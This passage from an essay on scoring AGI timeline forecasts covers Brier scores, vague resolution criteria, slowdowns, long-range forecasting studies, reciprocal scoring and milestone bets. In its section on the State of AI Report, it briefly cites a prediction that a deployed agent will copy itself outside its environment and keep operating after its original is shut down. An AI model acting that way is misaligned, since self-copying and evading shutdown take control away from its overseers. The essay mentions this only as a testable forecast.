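| Forecast made in January | Hana | Her Brier score | Ivan | His Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 60% | 0.36 | 30% | 0.09 |
| 2028 | 40% | 0.16 | 30% | 0.09 |
| 2029 | 10% | 0.01 | 30% | 0.09 |
| Average | | 0.18 | | 0.09 |

Hana beats Ivan if only their last forecasts count. Ivan does better over all three years because Hana's forecast was further from the truth for most of that time. If AGI had arrived in December 2029, she would have scored 0.44 and he would have scored 0.49. Revising a forecast doesn't in itself worsen the score under this rule, since someone who moved from 30% to 10% would have beaten Ivan.

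The rule should also keep counting a forecast that nobody updates, and it should compare two people only over the period when both had a forecast, since people who forecast later face an easier question. Scorers should repeat the calculation for several dates, such as 2028, 2030, 2035 and 2050, because a single date tests only one point on the distribution. This requires a probability for each date, but many published timelines give only a median.

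A prize for the best score would undermine the scoring rule. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) points out that people who want to finish in the top few have an incentive to distort their forecasts. Because the arrival of AGI is a single event, the best way to become famous for predicting it is to make an extreme forecast, and some of the many people who do so will be right by luck.

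### Has AGI arrived?

People may even disagree about whether the predicted event has happened. The Turing test in the Metaculus question on weakly general AI is based on the Loebner Prize, a contest last held in 2019. The question also limits the number of SAT exams in a system's training data. Outsiders could hardly confirm that a leading model meets this limit, because AI companies train models on much of the public web and don't publish full lists of what they used. A system could therefore clearly exceed the intended level of ability without meeting the written conditions. Metaculus can reinterpret or change the wording, but it then scores earlier forecasts against a different event.

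Both Metaculus questions also concern when a system becomes publicly known. If a company keeps AGI secret for a year, a correct forecast of when AGI will exist would be too early as an answer to either question.

Some people claim that AGI is already here, but Gary Marcus disputes that GPT-6 Astra qualifies. He had predicted in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027, so he and his critics could both claim to be right on the same evidence. Even with a list of specific tasks, people can disagree about how many a system has solved. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had agreed on such a list for a bet, and in the same article Marcus wrote that no system had solved "more than 4 (or maybe any)" of the tasks.

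The State of AI Report (2026), an annual industry review published in October, lists "AGI 2027." among its predictions for the coming year, with no definition beside it. It also predicts that a deployed agent will copy itself outside its environment and keep operating after someone shuts down the original, which is much easier to check. But even more detailed predictions often have unclear outcomes. The review graded ten of its predictions from 2025 as two hits, three misses and five partial successes. A two-word prediction of AGI could easily end up as another partial success.

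Vague predictions about intelligent machines are an old problem. Muehlhauser quotes a 1964 forecast that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and asks whether a machine that did well on IQ tests and nothing else would count as one. A panel vote, as in LEAP, avoids relying on outdated tests, but the result depends on who is on the panel and what they mean by AGI.

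The evidence is also weaker if the judges might be wrong about whether AGI has arrived. Suppose they have a 30% chance of missing a real arrival by 2029 and a 10% chance of announcing a false one. Fay's forecast then implies a 40% chance of an announcement (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1), and Gil's implies 17%. An announcement would multiply the odds favouring Fay over Gil by 2.3, compared with 4.2 if the judges made no errors. No announcement would multiply them by 0.72 instead of 0.57.

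### When a slowdown cancels the test

The AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so nobody will be able to score it if governments stop large training runs for two years. A few weeks' pause at one company is harder to classify, and the forecast's defenders and critics will each have a reason to classify it in their own favour.

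Forecasts that assume no slowdown can look wrong even when they are right, because slowdowns don't happen at random. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. Without any slowdown, AGI would arrive by 2029 in 90% of the fast cases and 10% of the slow ones, or 50% overall. But fast progress alarms people, so they impose a slowdown in 60% of the fast cases and only 10% of the slow ones. The forecast can be scored only in the remaining cases. Most of these are slow, so AGI arrives by 2029 in only about 35% of the cases scored. A forecaster who correctly said that AGI would have a 50% chance if nobody intervened would appear too optimistic.

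*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem with mask mandates during the Covid-19 pandemic. Governments are most likely to require masks when many people are dying. A forecaster may therefore expect more deaths with a mandate than without one, even though she is convinced that mandates save lives.

Forecasters can partly address this by publishing three probabilities: the chance of a slowdown, the chance of AGI if one happens, and the chance of AGI if it doesn't. Together these give an overall forecast that scorers can use whether or not there is a slowdown. The written criteria should also define a slowdown, for example as a fall of a stated size in the computing power companies use for training.

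The forecasts may affect the outcome. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasts of early dates can attract money and talent to AI, and can also prompt regulation. Their example is Moore's Law, which began as an observation about the number of components on a chip and became a target for chipmakers.

### Forecasts over 25 years

*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) is the most useful study of forecasts this long. It scores predictions that Tetlock collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and the 1997 group also forecast whether borders would change in 40 cases.

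Specialists in nuclear proliferation had an average Brier score of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for non-specialists (lower is better). When specialists gave an event more than a 50% chance, it failed to happen 23% of the time, about half the rate for non-specialists. Their scores worsened only from 0.02 for five-year forecasts to 0.05 for 25-year ones. On questions about borders, specialists had no advantage (0.097 against 0.092), and errors grew two and a half times as fast as on proliferation.

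The low scores partly reflect easy questions. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, and 65% of the answers in the study were zero. But the specialists also did better than a rule that assumed the actual frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they had few participants and chose slow-moving subjects in a calm period of history to give forecasters a chance. The study shows that accurate forecasts 25 years ahead are possible on some subjects, but it doesn't show that AGI is one of them.

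They suggest that specialists may have predicted nuclear proliferation well because the engineering behind nuclear weapons is well understood, while political science has no comparable account of when borders change. AGI resembles proliferation in one respect, since forecasters can track the chips and power stations companies are building. But if AGI also depends on an idea nobody has had yet, the arrival of that idea may be no easier to predict than a secession.

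The 1997 group's forecasts of nuclear war are a closer comparison to AGI forecasts, because they concern a single event with no recent precedent. Specialists gave nuclear war a 5% chance within ten years, and the others gave it 13%. No war happened, so the specialists scored better across the 10- and 25-year forecasts, with 0.01 against 0.06 (lower is better). If a nuclear war had started before 2007, they would have scored worse, with 0.85 against 0.73. We can't tell whether the specialists judged the risk correctly or were lucky.

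Muehlhauser looked for larger collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, and commissioned a new study of them. He found vague wording, forecasters who seldom gave probabilities, and usually no simple baseline for judging how hard the questions were. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with the best-known exercises had ever gone back to check the forecasts. The Good Judgment Project has much better data, but mostly from forecasts made one to six months ahead.

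*The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* is more sceptical, arguing that long-range forecasts read more like opinion polls than predictions. The proliferation results are a counterexample, but the description may fit AGI forecasts. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding whether AI researchers or superforecasters deserve more weight on AGI. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), specialists and superforecasters had incentives to share their best arguments during four months of discussion, but neither side materially changed the other's views. Long-run threats from AI were among their main disagreements.

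### Predicting what other forecasters will say

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters without waiting for the outcome. Organisers divide people with good forecasting records into two separate groups. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast, and closer predictions win larger prizes. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to agree on.

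Forecasters can also agree on other answers. Karger, Monrad and colleagues imagine three people who forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and who win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. Each outcome is stable because nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if everyone knows that at least one of them always does the careful work, and expects careful work to lead to the same answer, only 500 million remains stable.

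In a randomised experiment on questions with known answers, forecasters who used reciprocal scoring were about as accurate as those whom the organisers scored against the truth, and both groups beat a control group with no reward for accuracy. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) argues, however, that the set-up was closer to scoring people against a stand-in for the truth than to reciprocal scoring.

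For AGI, the main difficulty is that the two groups would read the same posts and watch the same benchmarks. If both put the median at 2030 because of a shared mistake, everyone wins the prize. Someone with good private reasons to expect 2045 who thinks the other group will say 2030 has an incentive to say 2030 too. Karger, Monrad and colleagues reply that large teams will usually find the same information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of discovering a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But this helps only with facts that people can look up, and two large teams can still make the same mistake about how far present AI is from AGI.

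*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that addresses part of this problem. The market may close at random after any forecast, and it pays most participants according to how well they predicted the final one. The last forecaster has more information, having seen everyone else's forecasts, so the final forecast is a reasonable substitute for the truth unless the last forecaster shares everyone's mistake. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, still see great value in reciprocal scoring, even if its benefits are modest and extend only one to five years ahead.

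### Bets and milestones

Fay and Gil could also bet. If Fay pays $30 now for the right to $100 if AGI arrives by the end of 2029, she expects to gain $20 and Gil expects to gain $18. A bet makes them put money behind their probabilities and agree on a definition of AGI. But it depends on the same single event, so its result is no stronger evidence than the ratios of 4.2 and 0.57. Long bets are also unattractive because, at 4% interest, $100 in ten years is worth $68 today, and Fay may think that money will matter much less after AGI.

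Forecasts of milestones can be checked sooner than forecasts of AGI. Suppose Fay gives a 70% chance that AI will reliably complete month-long software projects by the end of 2027, and Gil gives it 35%. Success would double the odds in favour of Fay's view, and failure would multiply them by 0.46. That failure would count more against her view than three years without AGI. Five such successes would multiply the odds by 32 if they were independent, but they may not be, because one better model might achieve several at once.

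A milestone helps only if the forecasters disagree about when AI will reach it. If Gil also expects AI to manage month-long projects by 2027 but thinks AGI needs some other ability, the forecasters would have to find a result that tests that ability.

Turning milestones into an AGI date also requires a model. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that if progress continued at 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the scenario's rapid advance from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. When they kept the 65% figure but allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, they put the advance between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

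Tetlock and colleagues recommend that opposing camps design tests together and write down beforehand how much each result would change their minds. Sarma and colleagues suggest that people with long timelines should reconsider if AI completes several-week software projects by itself or does more than half of AI research. People whose median forecast is between 2028 and 2030 should likewise name a result they expect by the end of 2027, and say how much later their forecast would move if it doesn't happen.
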